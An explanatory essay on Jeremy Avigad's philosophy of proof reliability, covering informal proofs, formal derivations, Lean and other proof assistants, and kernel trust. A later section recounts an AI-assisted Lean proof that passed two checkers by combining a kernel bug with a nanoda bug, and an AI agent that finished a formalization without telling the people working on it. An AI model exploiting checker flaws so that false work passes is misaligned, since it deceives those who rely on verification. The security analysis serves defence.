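# Jeremy Avigad on trust in machine-checked proofs and the reliability of mathematical inference

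## What does a machine-checked proof add to an ordinary one?

Jeremy Avigad is a logician and philosopher of mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of his writing is about what justifies believing that a mathematical proof is correct. In an article that *Synthese* published online in 2020, he gives an account of ordinary proofs, the kind in journals and textbooks, and explains how fallible readers can judge them reliably. In papers from 2014 to 2026, he explains why a proof deserves more confidence once a computer has checked it, and where doubt remains.

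According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, Avigad took his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1995 and joined the university's philosophy department a year later. He now also holds a chair in mathematical sciences. In September 2004 he finished a computer check of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among the whole numbers. Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006), in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, put its length at about 30,000 lines, including supporting material. The theorem became "some kind of a poster child for formalisation", in the words of *What is the point of computers?* (2021), partly because its proof mixes reasoning about whole numbers with reasoning about continuous quantities. Avigad later helped develop Lean, the software most of this field now uses, and led the writing of its documentation. The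 Lean community's *Admin team* page lists him among the elected members who oversee the community and its library. Since 2025 he has also directed the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, a three-year pilot with funding from the US National Science Foundation (Carnegie Mellon University, *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*).

### Informal proofs and formal derivations

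An informal proof is one written as mathematicians usually write, in ordinary language and symbols, without the routine steps. For example, here is an informal proof that any whole number m times an even number n is even. Suppose n is even, so that n = k + k for some whole number k. Then m × n = m × (k + k) = m × k + m × k, which is a number added to itself, so m × n is even. Readers have to supply the distributive law, which justifies multiplying out the bracket, but they accept this omission.

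A formal derivation leaves nothing for the reader to supply. It is a sequence of statements in a formal language, each of them either an axiom or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier statements. In the 1920s David Hilbert and his students used a system whose axioms include these two, where the arrow means "if ... then" and any statement may take the place of a letter:

- first axiom: A → (B → A)
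- second axiom: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

One of the rules, modus ponens, allows the step from A → B and A to B. In this system even "if A then A" takes five lines:

```
1. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A))   second axiom
2. A → ((A → A) → A)                                 first axiom
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A)                           modus ponens, 1 and 2
4. A → (A → A)                                       first axiom
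5. A → A                                             modus ponens, 3 and 4
```

A clerk with no idea what the arrow means could check these lines by comparing shapes, and so can a computer.

The formal language, the axioms and the rules together make up an axiomatic foundation, the standard for judging a derivation. *Foundations* (Avigad, 2021) sorts the foundations that current software uses into three families. In set theory, every object is a set, including numbers and functions. Simple type theory gives each expression a type, such as "integer" or "function from integers to integers", which limits what one can do with the expression. Dependent type theory, which includes Lean's foundation, allows more elaborate types and uses the same machinery to handle mathematical statements.

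In 1931 Kurt Gödel wrote that such systems captured all the methods of proof then in use. But hardly anyone expected mathematicians to write real mathematics in them. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who officially based their textbooks on set theory, gave up on full derivations almost at once, because even the smallest proof would have needed several hundred symbols.

### What a proof assistant does

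A proof assistant is software in which users write definitions, theorems and proofs that the computer checks. The user gives the line of argument, and the program removes the tedium by filling in many of the small steps. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist, created the proof assistant Lean in 2013, according to the *About* page of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. Lean's users share a library of formalized mathematics, Mathlib, which held more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems in late 2024, according to *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024).

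In Lean, the theorem about even numbers looks like this:

```
import Mathlib

example : ∀ m n : Nat, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The `import` line loads Mathlib, which defines a number as `Even` if it equals r + r for some r. The line that begins with `example` states the theorem that, for all natural numbers m and n (the whole numbers from 0 up), if n is even, then m * n is even. The proof starts after `:=`, and the word `by` means that it will be a list of instructions, which Lean's users call tactics. Each tactic is a small program that builds part of the formal derivation.

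The instruction `rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩` corresponds to "suppose" in the informal proof. It fixes m and n, assumes that n is even, and unpacks that assumption into a number k and the fact, labeled `hk`, that n = k + k. It remains to show that m * n is some number added to itself. The line `use m * k` supplies that number, which leaves the equation m * n = m * k + m * k to prove. Then `rw [hk]` rewrites n as k + k, and `ring` proves the resulting equation by the laws of algebra, including the one that the informal proof skipped. The part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the finished derivation against the foundation. If the check succeeds, the only sign is that no error message appears.

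Machine checking adds nothing for a theorem this easy, but it becomes useful when a proof depends on assumptions that its author has stopped noticing. Avigad and colleagues give a good small example in their 2024 article. An eigenvector of a linear map is a nonzero vector that the map multiplies by some number, called its eigenvalue. If x and y are eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, they are linearly independent: ax + by = 0 only when a and b are both zero. After proving this in Lean for ordinary vector spaces, Avigad and colleagues loosened the hypotheses to see where the proof would fail. They let the multipliers come from an arbitrary ring, a number system in which division may be impossible. The check failed at the first step of the calculation, which works only if the order of multiplication makes no difference. They added that assumption, and the check failed at the last step,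 which depends on the rule that a multiplier times a vector is zero only if one of the two is zero. With both assumptions in place, the original proof passed unchanged, and they had a more general theorem. A careful human reader might have caught both points, but a person can also accept a proof without checking such details.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Journals have always relied on referees, specialists in the field, to check submitted proofs. In 2014 Avigad and John Harrison, an Intel engineer who had built the proof assistant HOL Light, argued that refereeing was no longer enough, because referees make mistakes and proofs keep getting longer and relying more on computation.

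Ordinary checking failed in some of the cases they collected and succeeded in others. A faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map, appeared in 1879 and stood for a decade before anyone pointed out the flaw. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, unaware of a gap that took until 2001 and another 1,221 pages to fill. But referees found the mistake in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had only minor gaps, though mathematicians needed until 2006, three years after he posted the last part, to establish that.

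Avigad and Harrison's main example is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of mathematics and calculations that took about 40,000 lines of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who by Avigad and Harrison's account studied the proof for four years and came back "99% certain". Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The *Annals* published it anyway, and then stopped trying to check computer code in submissions.

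Hales found this unsatisfying and decided to have a computer check both the 300 pages and the calculations. He called the project Flyspeck, a word for close scrutiny that contains the initials of "formal proof" and "Kepler". The calculations involved listing a large class of combinatorial structures, proving bounds on many systems of linear inequalities, and proving about 1,000 nonlinear inequalities.

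For the inequalities, Hales's team separated finding a proof from checking it. For example, if 2x + y is at most 6 and y is at most 4, halving both inequalities and adding them shows that x + y is at most 5. Finding the right multipliers can be hard when there are hundreds of inequalities, but checking them takes only arithmetic. The team therefore used fast, unverified programs to search for certificates such as these multipliers, then built formal derivations from them. Because the proof assistant checked each derivation, a bug in the search program could waste time but could not cause a false inequality to be accepted.

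The team finished in August 2014, a few months after Avigad and Harrison's article appeared. Most of the derivation is in HOL Light, and the list of combinatorial structures is in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Hales first estimated that the project would take 20 person-years, and he suspected that it had taken more.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture probably didn't change anyone's belief in the result by much. Mathematicians had celebrated it long before, although the formal proof did provide the clear verdict that the referees could not. The Feit–Thompson theorem, a 1963 result about finite groups with a 255-page proof, is a similar case. Georges Gonthier and his group spent six years on a formal proof of some 150,000 lines, and they found numerous errors and gaps in the texts they followed, none of them fatal. One could fairly take both projects as evidence that the traditional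 way of checking proofs works, but they concern famous theorems, which get far more scrutiny than most. In 1998 Carlos Simpson found a counterexample to the main result of a 1989 paper co-written by Vladimir Voevodsky, later a Fields medallist. Voevodsky eventually turned to proof assistants because he thought his subject needed them.

All of these formal proofs took years of human labour, and in 2014 Avigad and Harrison saw "little realistic hope" that automated provers would routinely prove deep results. That judgement is now out of date. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that an AI agent resolved 9 of Paul Erdős's open problems with proofs in Lean. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) expects that AI will soon prove theorems better than people can.

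### Legitimacy, correctness and understanding

Avigad and Harrison separate three questions about a proof: whether its methods are legitimate in mathematics, whether it uses those methods correctly, and whether it gives the reader any understanding. A proof assistant checks correctness, relative to a foundation that somebody has chosen.

Disputes over which mathematical methods are legitimate are old. George Berkeley attacked the method of the calculus in 1734, and mathematicians of the early twentieth century argued over whether one may assume that, for any statement about an infinite collection, either the statement or its negation is true. Checking a proof by computer cannot settle such a dispute, because the program applies whatever rules its designers built in. According to Avigad and colleagues, Isabelle confirmed in 2004 that the prime number theorem follows from the axioms of higher-order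 logic together with an axiom asserting that an infinite set exists. Anyone who rejects one of those axioms can accept this result and still doubt the theorem.

The choice of foundation can determine whether a statement is true. Voevodsky proposed adding an axiom to dependent type theory that makes any two types with the same structure identical. The corresponding claim is false in set theory, because the elements of {1, 2} and {3, 4} can be matched one to one, but only the first set contains 1. Avigad appeals to intuition, training and respect for the history of mathematics to support the belief that a foundation is sound, and he calls this "a matter of theology as much as science".

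Once the foundation is fixed, correctness can be checked mechanically. On the usual view, referees estimate whether someone could turn an informal proof into a formal derivation. A proof assistant removes the need for this estimate by checking an actual derivation.

Many mathematicians care most about understanding. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the proofs people can follow and check for themselves "are what is most important to us" and are quite different from formal proofs. Avigad and Harrison largely concede this. They want formal proofs to supplement ordinary exposition, and ask only that mathematicians count correctness among the things that matter.

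By 2026 Avigad was blunter, and judged one finished formalization "close to worthless" on its own, since nobody had ever doubted the result. It was a formalization of Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A group of mostly early-career mathematicians had worked on it for almost two years when a company used its AI agent to complete it without telling them. The group had taken on the project to understand Viazovska's mathematics better and to build libraries that later work could use.

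## How can ordinary proofs be reliable if one wrong step ruins a formal derivation?

Mathematicians accepted Viazovska's theorem years before anyone had a formal derivation of it. As they nearly always do, they relied on people reading an informal proof. In his *Synthese* article *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) asks how such readings can be reliable if correctness depends on a derivation that nobody has seen.

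### The standard view

Avigad defends what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal claim is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls the view almost an orthodoxy among today's mathematicians and traces it to Bourbaki and Saunders Mac Lane. Mac Lane wanted a proof to be detailed enough for "a routine translation" into a formal one, but Avigad says only that a correct proof can become a derivation "with enough work". Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, report that for Avigad this work may include filling gaps and correcting errors.

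His case starts with a reader who questions a proof, asking how the author defines a term or why a claim follows. Each answer may raise another question. If the proof is correct and its author capable, the questions eventually reach terms and steps that everyone accepts, and a foundation supplies definitions and rules for those. Most mathematicians could not list the axioms of any foundation, but they can rely on one without knowing its axioms. It usually doesn't matter which foundation they rely on, since logicians can interpret the common ones in one another.

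Avigad draws his evidence from formalization projects. By 2020, besides the Feit–Thompson and Kepler projects, there were libraries of formal proofs covering most undergraduate subjects. He writes that participants starting such a project ask how to proceed and how long it will take, not whether formalization is possible. They find mistakes in published proofs, but they treat these as ordinary mistakes, not as signs that a correct proof lacks a formal counterpart. Even theorems that seem to rest on pictures have formal proofs. The Jordan curve theorem states that a closed loop in the plane that never crosses itself has an inside and an outside. It looks obvious in a drawing, and Hales published a formal proof of it in 2007.

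### The arithmetic of error

A sequence of inferences is not a derivation if even one of them is invalid. Suppose that a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, independently of the others. The chance of judging all n steps correctly is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps, under 14% for 200, under 2% for 400 and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Avigad notes that even a straightforward result in number theory can take thousands of inferences in set theory.

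An informal proof has far fewer steps, but on the standard view the reader must also judge the steps it leaves out. Someone who cannot reliably check a complete derivation can hardly do better with less information. Proofs also cite earlier theorems, and an error in the proof of any of them undermines the result. By this calculation, mathematicians should almost never be right about a long proof. They are clearly right about many, so the calculation must leave something out.

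The philosopher Jody Azzouni, another defender of formal derivations, argued in 2004 that an informal proof "indicates" a derivation. He later dropped that phrase because it implied that mathematicians were unknowingly responding to "a background of nonexistent formal derivations", as Larvor (2022) recounts in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*. Azzouni proposed instead that people use "inference packages", which let them take large steps without going through the formal detail. Hamami, who also defends formal derivations, proposes that training gives readers procedures for expanding each step into smaller ones, until they reach theorems or patterns they already know. Avigad thinks this is essentially right. But readers often feel sure of a step without expanding it fully, and even a short paper can contain hundreds of steps where they might go wrong.

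### Proofs that survive their mistakes

Avigad begins with the fact that a published proof can contain an error and still establish its theorem. Mathematicians still give a paper credit if its author misstates a lemma (a preliminary result) but the repair is minor. Hamami (2020) similarly allows, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, that mathematicians may sometimes produce faulty proofs, as long as they repair or reject them over time.

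Avigad therefore compares proofs to engineered objects, which have to work despite defects in their materials. A proof has parts and a plan that connects them. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters' motives, but cannot reliably say how often the letter p occurs. Avigad writes that "we have a chance" of judging a proof reliably if doing so is like judging the plot.

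He describes three general strategies that make proofs easier to judge in this way. One is to isolate and minimize the critical information. Someone explaining how to get from New York to San Francisco gives the flight schedule and the address, and assumes that the listener knows about taxis. An author can likewise present a proof as a variation on a familiar one, which gives the reader fewer chances to make a mistake.

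Authors also try to make errors as easy as possible to spot. Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein showed a sum that a computer algebra system had worked out. Every term was zero or positive, yet the answer was negative. Borwein counted this in the system's favour, because people tend to accept a wrong answer that looks right, and nobody could accept this one. A good proof similarly makes claims whose errors would be obvious.

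The remaining strategy is to use redundancy, by having more than one way to reach a conclusion. If three routes each fail a quarter of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 64 (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4), or less than 2%. Avigad states the condition of independence, but it is hard to meet. Three proofs of a theorem may all cite the same lemma. If errors in that lemma caused all the failures, the three proofs would fail together a quarter of the time, and the extra proofs would add no reliability. The same caution applies when several programs check one derivation.

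Avigad then lists eight practices that put these strategies to work (his numbering ends at 9 because it skips 8).

| Practice | How it helps a reader | Strategies it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reason by analogy | The reader checks only where a new case differs from a familiar one | All three |
| Modularize | The reader checks each lemma separately, and the author can repair one without altering the rest | All three |
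| Generalize | A lemma with few assumptions leaves less to keep track of and invites counterexamples | Less information, exposure |
| Use algebraic abstraction | One proof from a short list of axioms covers every structure that satisfies them | All three |
| Collect examples | The reader tries a claim on known cases, including odd ones | Exposure |
| Classify | The reader knows which kinds of case might break a claim | Exposure, redundancy |
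| Develop complementary approaches | Different arguments support the same result | Redundancy |
| Visualize | A picture brings out the relevant facts and suggests counterexamples | Less information, exposure |

Mathematicians usually state their lemmas as strongly as they can, even though a stronger claim is more likely to be false than one that gives only what the theorem needs. Avigad explains this generalizing as a way to dare the reader to find a counterexample.

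### An analogy that holds and a formula that fails

Avigad illustrates reasoning by analogy with prime factorization. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. With negative numbers, one also has to ignore signs, since 6 is both 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3).

The usual proof uses division with remainder. For any integers a and b, with b not zero, there are integers q and r such that a = qb + r and r is smaller in size than b. Repeating such divisions shows that if a prime p does not divide m, then xp + ym = 1 for some integers x and y. Multiplying by n gives xpn + ymn = n. If p divides mn, it divides both terms on the left, so it divides n. A prime that divides a product therefore divides one of the factors, so two prime factorizations of the same number contain the same primes.

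The Gaussian integers are the complex numbers u + vi, where u and v are integers and i is the square root of −1. They factor uniquely too. A reader who knows the proof for ordinary integers can skip most of it and look for places where the change of numbers might matter:

- **Signs.** One now has to ignore factors of i and −i as well as −1.
- **Division.** The size of u + vi is its distance from zero in the plane. Gaussian integers form a square grid, so the exact quotient a/b is never more than about 0.71 from some grid point q. The remainder a − qb is then at most 0.71 times the size of b. For example, (5 + 3i)/(2 + i) is 2.6 + 0.2i. The nearest grid point is 3, which leaves a remainder of −1.
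- **Stopping.** The repeated divisions must come to an end. They do, because the squares of the sizes are whole numbers and cannot shrink forever.

The rest of the proof carries over. Asking the same questions would also reveal a false analogy. The numbers u + v√−5 form a more stretched grid, where some quotients lie more than 1 away from every grid point, so the division step fails. Unique factorization also fails, because 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Algebraists have turned the successful analogy into a general theorem that every Euclidean domain, meaning a system with a suitable division, has unique factorization.

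Avigad's other example is a mistake about groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of a shape, where ab means doing b and then a. Suppose an author writes (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ, which is correct for ordinary numbers. When n is 2, this replaces abab with aabb, swapping the middle b and a. Mathematicians classify groups by whether the order of operations matters, and call those where it does nonabelian, so a trained reader knows at once to check the nonabelian case.

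The formula (ab)² = a²b² fails in the smallest nonabelian group, which consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Let a and b be flips about two different axes. Doing the same flip twice changes nothing, so a²b² leaves the triangle as it was. But ab is a rotation by 120 degrees, so (ab)² is a rotation by 240 degrees. If the author's group is abelian, the step is still correct, and the author only has to give that reason.

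### Which derivation, and does it exist?

In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014, extending a 2009 paper), Pelc argues that formal derivations may be too long for anyone ever to check. He imagines every particle in the observable universe checking one step per Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, until the universe runs down. Their total is an upper limit on the length of a checkable derivation, and nobody has shown that the shortest derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem is within it. Pelc concludes that the supposed existence of a derivation cannot add to anyone's confidence in the theorem.

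Avigad replies in a footnote that formal verification has shown "rather conclusively" that complex theorems have formal counterparts a machine can check. This is established for theorems that people have formalized, and it is reasonable to infer it for the others from that growing sample. Pelc grants that derivations would add confidence if they were short and authors could deposit them in a public archive, where later authors could cite them without repeating them. He called this purely hypothetical, but Mathlib now works in much the same way.

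Fenner Tanswell objected in 2015 that an informal proof usually has many formalizations, so its correctness can't depend on a particular one. Avigad sees this as an advantage, since many possible derivations mean many ways to succeed. In *Accepted proofs*, the number theorist Andrew Granville (2023) asks which formalization is the correct one. He points out that two people might formalize Pythagoras's theorem very differently, and that somebody would have to say when two proofs are the same. But if any derivation of the theorem will do, nobody has to choose among them. Granville also denies that Avigad's view reflects any consensus, and remarks that a recent result of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze apparently became a theorem for Avigad only when Lean accepted it. That remark doesn't count against the standard view, which requires only that a derivation exist, not that anyone has written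 it down.

If any derivation of the result is accepted, however, an invalid proof can pass as a valid one. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, and a derivation of 16/64 = 1/4 certainly exists, yet the cancelling proves nothing. DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that the existence of a derivation supports a theorem, but not any particular proof of it. To support the proof, a derivation has to follow the proof's reasoning, and they find that philosophers on both sides have taken this relation for granted. Avigad needs this relation because he holds that a correct proof can itself be turned into a derivation. Granville's question about when two proofs are the same is therefore a fair one.

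### Larvor's challenge

Yehuda Rav, whose 1999 paper began much of this debate, held that informal proofs work by conveying meaning. In a proof, the reader usually learns that one claim follows from another and has to work out why from an understanding of the subject. Rav thought that no formal system could capture this. Avigad agrees that readers rely on understanding, but he thinks an inquiry that stops there has failed. With his eight practices, he tries to say what that understanding consists of.

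The philosopher Brendan Larvor admires the list and accepts its details, but observes that it never mentions formal derivations. The reader who tests (ab)² on a triangle is thinking about flips and rotations, not axioms. According to Larvor, the practices explain how informal proofs preserve truth, and one of Rav's followers could have written the same list. He calls it "agnostic" between the rival accounts of correctness. If anything, he thinks, it favours the critics, because it suggests that in practice mathematicians simply require a proof to be sound.

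Larvor also asks what Avigad takes an informal proof to be. Avigad compares it to compressed data, as though it were a derivation in shorthand, but also to the plot of a novel, and nobody can produce a novel by decompressing its plot. Larvor's own example is the puzzle of showing that, for any two potatoes, there is a closed loop on one skin with the same size and shape as a loop on the other. The solution is to imagine pushing one potato's surface through the other's, so that the surfaces meet in a loop that lies on both. One could restate this argument in set theory, but Larvor would count that as a creative act rather than unpacking what was already there. Avigad comes close to this view when he comments to Weatherall and Wolfson that formalizing may take more than translation.

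Larvor is right about the list. Avigad shows by example how the practices help people catch false steps and confirm true ones, though he doesn't measure how often they succeed. The practices can fail for years, as they did with the false result that Voevodsky published in 1989. To infer from a proof's correctness that it has a derivation, Avigad needs the further premise that correct informal arguments can generally be formalized. The formalization projects support this premise well, and Larvor accepts it. So it is reasonable to believe that a well-tested proof has a derivation, but it doesn't follow that the derivation makes the proof correct.

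Some of the practices, such as dividing a proof into lemmas and working from axioms, carry over to formal proofs fairly smoothly and help a reader see how to spell out a particular argument. Having many proofs of one theorem is further from formal derivation. Mathematicians have published more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers leave the same remainders as squares. These proofs leave little doubt about the theorem, but they would not show that a new proof of it was correct.

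Avigad argues for keeping derivations as the standard. In his view, anyone who separates correctness from formalizability must give another account of correctness, and leaves it "utterly mysterious" that formalization keeps succeeding. Weatherall and Wolfson can explain this success, because logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already accepted, so the two should agree. They compare treating derivations as the source of correctness to saying that the earth orbits the sun because the theory of gravitation predicts it.

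Their own account of correctness is less helpful. They define it as what would survive indefinite scrutiny by mathematicians, which doesn't tell a referee what to look for. Larvor concedes that Rav's side still has to explain why mathematics is so reliable, since most of the eight practices would be good advice for lawyers and historians too. The standard view offers at least part of an explanation, which is that mathematicians who disagree about a step can break it into smaller ones until they reach rules they all accept. Lawyers and historians usually cannot do this.

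## Why trust the program that checks the proof?

Mathematicians who use a proof assistant don't have to argue about whether a step is small enough, but they do have to trust a program. In 2014 Avigad and Harrison asked why anyone should believe a proof assistant when it certifies a proof, given that proof assistants are complicated software and all software has bugs.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, list "Regress" as one of three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. They open with a line from Imre Lakatos's dialogue *Proofs and Refutations*: "How do we know that proof checking is always accurate?" A second program could check the first, but then something has to check the second. Avigad and Harrison don't claim to end this regress, but they answer that designers can make the part of the program that must be trusted very small, and that other people can then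 recheck its work or even prove it correct.

### How a small kernel guards a large program

Most of the code in a proof assistant searches for proofs, and none of that code has to be correct. As with the search programs in the Kepler project, a bug in it can waste time, but the proof assistant will accept a bad proof only if the kernel is faulty too.

Robin Milner found a neat way to enforce this for LCF, a proof checker he built in 1972. In an LCF-style system, theorems are a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create. A kernel for Hilbert's two axioms and modus ponens could offer the rest of the program just this:

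```
type thm
val axiom1 : term -> term -> thm
val axiom2 : term -> term -> term -> thm
val mp     : thm -> thm -> thm
```

Here a `term` is any statement and a `thm` is a proved one. The function `axiom1` takes two statements and returns the matching instance of the first axiom, and `axiom2` does the same for the second axiom with three. The function `mp` takes the theorems A → B and A and returns B, or stops with an error if the two don't fit together. The five-line derivation of "if A then A" becomes a single expression, with `a` for A and `s` for A → A:

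```
mp (mp (axiom2 a s a) (axiom1 a s)) (axiom1 a a)
```

A tactic may use thousands of lines of code to choose which kernel functions to call, but it can only produce a theorem by calling them. Harrison's HOL Light follows this design, and in 2014 its kernel was about 400 lines long.

An LCF-style system can discard the calls once it has the theorem. Lean in effect keeps them by storing a proof object much like the expression above. Its kernel checks that object, and so can any other program that implements the rules. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk defined the de Bruijn criterion as the requirement that a small independent program be able to check a system's proofs. They named it after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath was one of the earliest proof systems. Some LCF-style systems can also meet the criterion by writing out a record of their steps.

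Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, considers proof objects a waste of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. He also objects to how much some kernels contain. Lean's kernel includes inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members, as 0 and "add one" build the natural numbers. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, developers construct such types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one could have constructed has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

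Even a perfect kernel is only part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work for a "checked" verdict to be right. Long calculations can enlarge that base unless the kernel justifies every step, as it did for the inequalities in the Kepler proof. In his formal proof of the four-colour theorem, Gonthier proved an algorithm correct and let the proof assistant's trusted core run it. Tobias Nipkow and colleagues listed the Kepler proof's combinatorial structures by extracting a program from formal definitions and running it separately. This is faster, but it also requires trusting the extraction and the compiler.

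Users also have to trust what Lean displays on the screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean putting blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting pieces out of text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

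Lean's kernel failed in July 2026 on a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, written in Lean with AI assistance, on July 25. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

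The disproof established nothing about the conjecture. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which every statement follows. Anyone could have used the same bug to "prove" the Collatz conjecture as well. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The bug was in the treatment of nested inductive types. A simple example is a tree, each node of which holds a list of smaller trees:

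```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The definition of `Tree` uses `List Tree`, which refers back to `Tree`. The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, in this case a special-purpose list of trees, and working with that. A definition could also use boxes instead of lists, where each type of box is labeled with a number that nothing inside the box depends on. Programmers call such a label a phantom parameter. The auxiliary type leaves the label out, so the kernel never checked that it was a number. Someone could get the kernel to accept a proof of `False` by putting an ill-formed expression in place of the label.

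Nobody could have triggered this bug through ordinary use, because Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's language, checks the labels and rejects bad ones. To trigger it, someone had to write a metaprogram, which here means code that passes definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura therefore describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's theory.

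The mistake was still serious. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected, along with a test release of 4.33. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be dishonest, but the exploit worked there too, according to the release notes in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026).

Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process, and proof objects make that separation possible. This is a good reply to Paulson's complaint about the spare car. Milner's protected data type stops a buggy tactic, but if the author of a proof might be hostile, it is safer to check the proof with another program. Paulson's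 point about large kernels still holds, since the bug was in machinery that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel.

### How much do extra checkers help?

Avigad and Harrison wrote that even if every verifier has bugs, the odds that a faulty inference gets past several of them shrink "dramatically". This is true if the verifiers fail independently. In that case, if each verifier has probability q of missing a given error, the probability that k verifiers all miss it is qᵏ. But independence is as hard to ensure for verifiers as it is for several proofs of one theorem.

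But the checkers may share a flaw. If a shared flaw makes them all miss the error with probability c, and they otherwise fail independently, the probability that they all miss it is c + (1 − c)qᵏ. The table uses invented but plausible numbers, with q at 1% and c at either 0 or 0.1%.

| Checkers | All miss the error, no shared flaw | All miss the error, shared flaw one time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
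| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

When checkers share a flaw, the second checker provides nearly all the reduction in risk that extra checkers can provide, and adding more cannot bring the risk below one in a thousand. Reducing the risk further requires making c smaller by using checkers that have less in common.

The July bug is an example of a shared flaw. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the kernel's treatment of inductive types, so running both would not have protected against it.

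Nanoda did check the labels, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that pick one component out of a structured object. In the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, Kumar's proof had an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. The nanoda bug had been reported by Jeremy Chen and fixed only a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

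The formula applies only to errors that arise independently of the checkers, such as typing mistakes, so it doesn't cover a case like this. If an author knows of one bug in each checker and can combine them in a single proof, that proof passes every time, however rare each bug is. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof, so anyone who relies on several checkers has to keep all of them current.

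Paulson wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one that he found. These mistakes were found by a deliberate search, not in proofs that anyone relied on, but they show that an independent checker can catch errors that a kernel misses.

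### Proving the kernel correct

One can also prove mathematically that a kernel works correctly. In 2014 Avigad and Harrison cited experiments of this kind, including Bruno Barras's work on a simplified version of the proof assistant Coq and Harrison's on HOL Light. Paulson now recommends Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to people who care most about soundness.

The longest-running effort for Lean is lean4lean, a project by Carneiro, who helped start Mathlib in 2017 as Avigad's graduate student. It combines a working checker with a formal account of Lean's type theory and an unfinished proof that the checker follows the theory. In July 2026 the consistency part of that proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to complete that part. This is plausible, because it's impossible to prove that the kernel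 checks every label if it doesn't. The bug also shows that verifying part of a program guarantees little about the rest.

Another project finished first. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's AI model Claude, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can be interpreted as statements about sets that are all true. No such model could make `False` true, so con-leche, run as written, can't accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and de Moura mentions no theorem that failed, which is good evidence that the library never depended on a bug in the old kernel.

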